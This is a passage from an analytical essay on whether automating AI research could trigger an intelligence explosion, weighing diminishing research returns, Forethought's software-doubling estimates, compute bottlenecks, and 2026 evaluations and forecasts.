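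Yudkowsky accepted that civilisation contains feedback loops but replied that some loops, such as the one involving neutrons in a nuclear bomb, are much faster than others. He also imagined AI researchers who could think 1,000 times faster, with access to computers but no new experiments in physics or biology. He guessed that their progress might speed up only 50-fold, because they would have to wait for computers to finish their experiments. If researchers instead kept their present brains and got computers 1,000 times as fast, he guessed a speed-up of at most fivefold. If Chollet were right that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI, the faster brains should have made hardly any difference.

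Yudkowsky answered the point about bottlenecks by saying that people look for ways round them and often succeed, which is why the world economy kept growing instead of running out of wheat in 1200. His best example against the power of accumulated culture is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and surpassed centuries of human knowledge of the game in three days. This shows that one system can sometimes overtake what a civilisation has learned. But most research doesn't allow millions of easy trials with a clear result each time, as Go does.

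Chollet also wrote that self-improving systems don't achieve exponential progress in practice, and Yudkowsky pointed to the exponential growth of world output as a counterexample. That is a reasonable answer to such a general claim, but output is a poor measure of scientific progress, partly because the number of workers and researchers grew too. When Chollet turned to modern science, Yudkowsky wrote, "I broadly agree with respect to recent history". He blamed human bureaucracies and thought we might also be running out of physics to discover.

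This concession matters more than Yudkowsky suggests. If exponentially growing effort has produced only constant progress, each doubling of effort has added about the same amount. A single well-organised AI might avoid these diminishing returns if bureaucracy is to blame, but it will face the same difficulty if the problems themselves have become harder. Yudkowsky gave no measurements to separate the two explanations. Ekerdt and Wu's evidence that researchers' average ability has fallen suggests that this explains part of the slowdown, but neither falling ability nor bureaucracy easily explains the whole decline in the chip industry's research productivity.

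### A feature of problems or of researchers?

Thorstad argues that the underlying difficulty comes from the problems themselves. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where even a better fisher catches the easiest fish first. He accepts that AIs doing research would avoid some human limits, such as having to learn everything that came before, but he thinks they would still run out of easy discoveries.

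Falling research productivity can stop an intelligence explosion only if it falls faster than the researchers improve. If each doubling of technology also doubles research capacity, progress slows only when β, Bloom and colleagues' measure of how much harder ideas become to find, is above 1. They estimate β at 0.2 for chips, so the chip industry would speed up if its products could do its research, even though its research productivity has fallen sharply. Their estimate for the whole economy is 3.4, and a self-improving system with that β would slow down quickly.

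The singularity hypothesis that Thorstad rejects requires accelerating growth to continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He points out that even a small decline in research productivity would add up over many rounds of improvement. For the same reason, he isn't persuaded when the philosopher David Chalmers argues that a small difference between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed. Turing worked at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so this example can't show that high returns would last. The evidence from human evolution has a similar weakness.

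Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing has produced at best linear gains in performance, for instance in chess and Go ratings. Whether gains look linear depends partly on the scale. If each doubling of computing power adds 70 Elo points, a chess program's odds against a fixed opponent rise by about 50% with each doubling, so the odds grow exponentially too. Thorstad's other examples, such as weather prediction, don't depend on a rating system, but they still don't measure how much research a system can do, which is the quantity in the equation.

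In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson answer critics such as Thorstad by distinguishing a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weaker one, which they consider much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. This is a fair reply, because a burst of progress could be dangerous even if it ended well short of what Thorstad describes. They also argue that evidence from machine learning makes strong growth plausible, and they model the conditions it would need.

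Their model's default assumption is that doubling effective computing doubles research effort. This is uncertain. Copies of one AI share the same blind spots, but they can work on different tasks, and a company that copies its best researcher doesn't have to hire weaker ones. Yudkowsky, who expects an intelligence explosion, thinks that extra minds would help less than faster or larger ones, and that better-designed minds would help most.

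Gwern's *Scientific stagnation* takes diminishing returns seriously but still considers an explosion possible. A healthy genius today is clever in basically the same ways as one 1,500 years ago, so human research could level off while full AI starts its own S-curve, which might level off much later and much higher. This is consistent with what we know about stalls in human science, but it is only a possibility, because the human curve doesn't show how high the next one would go.

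### How many doublings does research buy?

To estimate a for AI, we need to know how quickly AI software improves as research accumulates. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses r for the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Software here means everything except hardware, including training methods and data, and its quality doubles when the same hardware can do twice as much useful thinking.

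In one of Forethought's examples, a single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers need a month and a half, and the doublings keep getting faster. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

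That threshold corresponds to r = 1. If the amount of research done each month is proportional to the quality of the software, we can convert r to the exponent in the earlier equation:

a = 2 − 1/r

The table shows what this implies if the first doubling takes a month and r stays constant:

| r | a | Each doubling takes | Time to improve 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | twice as long as the last | 85 years |
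| 0.7 | 0.57 | 35% longer | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1 | the same time | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 1.29 | 18% less time | 5 months |
| 2 | 1.5 | 29% less time | 3 months |
| 4 | 1.75 | 41% less time | 2.5 months |

Forethought relies mainly on estimates by Epoch AI. The central estimates of r were 1.4 for computer vision (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data a program needs to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought then raised its estimate because these figures leave out improvements made after training and new abilities that efficiency doesn't capture. Its best guess was between about 1 and 4.

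These figures are rough. The computer vision estimate measured effort by the number of researchers, whose average ability may have changed over the period. It also measured training efficiency, whereas Forethought's example depends on how efficiently a system runs. Each of the two upward adjustments could be as large as a factor of two, but is based on much less evidence than the original estimates.

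Even a slowdown could begin with rapid progress. With r at 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first ten months, which Forethought considers roughly similar to the yearly improvement in the best AI systems at the time of writing, including gains from more hardware. r must also fall eventually, because there is presumably a limit to what any software can do with a given computer. Forethought argues that this limit is unlikely to be only just above human ability. That seems plausible, since humans were simply the first species on Earth able to do science.

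### Would computing become the bottleneck?

All these estimates come from years when researchers had more and more computing power, and they may have found many of their improvements only because it let them test ideas on a larger scale. If an AI had to improve itself on a fixed number of chips, it would lose this source of progress.

In Hoffman's model, the same software research can lead to an explosion if hardware grows and a slowdown if it doesn't. Suppose a system's ability is S^0.7 × H^0.7, where S is software quality and H is the amount of hardware. If the system can use its ability to increase both, the exponents add up to 1.4 and percentage growth speeds up. If H is fixed, only the first 0.7 counts, and percentage growth slows down. The exponents are invented for illustration.

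Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs, so researchers could run more experiments on the same chips. They could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of its model GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could design tests more carefully, stop failing tests early and concentrate on methods that need little computing, such as better prompts.

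But Forethought also gives a good reason to doubt these replies. Whenever researchers get larger computers, they can test some easy improvements that nobody could have tested before. On fixed hardware, that supply would stop, and the difficulty of finding further improvements might rise much faster than in the past. Forethought therefore lowered its estimate of r to between about 0.5 and 2. According to the table, a 1,000-fold improvement would then take between three months and 85 years. We can't tell from the evidence which side of the threshold we are on.

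Yudkowsky's guesses in his reply to Chollet point to the same problem. If researchers who think 1,000 times faster make progress only 50 times faster, each doubling of their speed increases the pace of research by about 48%. If that also held for doublings in the quality of AI software, r would need to be above about 1.8, rather than 1, for progress to accelerate. We shouldn't put much weight on a guess, but this one shows that even someone who expects an explosion allows for a large bottleneck.

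Training time could also slow an intelligence explosion, since companies may spend months training each new model. Forethought expects this to delay an explosion more than prevent it, because companies could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could cut training time to a third and still train a model with ten times as much effective compute.

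### What the evidence from 2026 adds

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well AI systems use limited computing on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so differences in programming skill shouldn't have affected the comparison. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

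If this carries over to real research, AI researchers could get more out of a fixed number of chips than Forethought's pessimistic case assumes. Doubling every three months for a year would make the researchers 16 times as efficient. But the trend comes from successive models that companies built with growing resources, so it doesn't show that models could sustain it by themselves on fixed hardware. The eight tasks are also a small sample of what researchers do.

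AI systems did much worse when they had to judge an idea without running an experiment. For a test called TASTE, Anthropic used a model to write proposals for AI safety research, then asked experienced researchers which ones they preferred. The test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a human researcher is estimated to agree with its answers 77% of the time. Baig, Joren and Benton reported in August that the best model agreed 60% of the time, or on about 55 pairs, compared with 46 expected from random guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one below it.

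The two results are compatible. A researcher can learn from an experiment that a choice was bad and choose better next time, but may have to pick a whole research direction long before the results arrive. If AI systems remain weak at choosing directions, human judgement could become the bottleneck in AI research even after experiments are automated. Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of this skill, though, because the experts may be wrong about which proposals would succeed.

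Forecasters interpreted the year's progress very differently. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

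The proofs of 2026 show that a large improvement in the searcher can end stalls quickly. They are weaker evidence about AI research, which lies somewhere between mathematics and biology. A computer can often score an experiment automatically, but running it may take thousands of chips. Patel's forecast therefore depends on whether AI systems can choose well enough which experiments to run with the chips they have, and *TasteVal* is better evidence about that than the proofs are.

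In a debate that Patel hosted on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil estimated about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. That is much slower than Patel's forecast, but a 20% chance within about two years is still high for an unprecedented event. Forethought's range for r includes values on both sides of the threshold, so neither forecast seems unreasonable.

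In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones. Their argument resembles Chollet's point about bottlenecks, but it doesn't require progress in AI itself to be slow. For example, a company could double the quality of its software every month while hospitals took years to adopt any of it.
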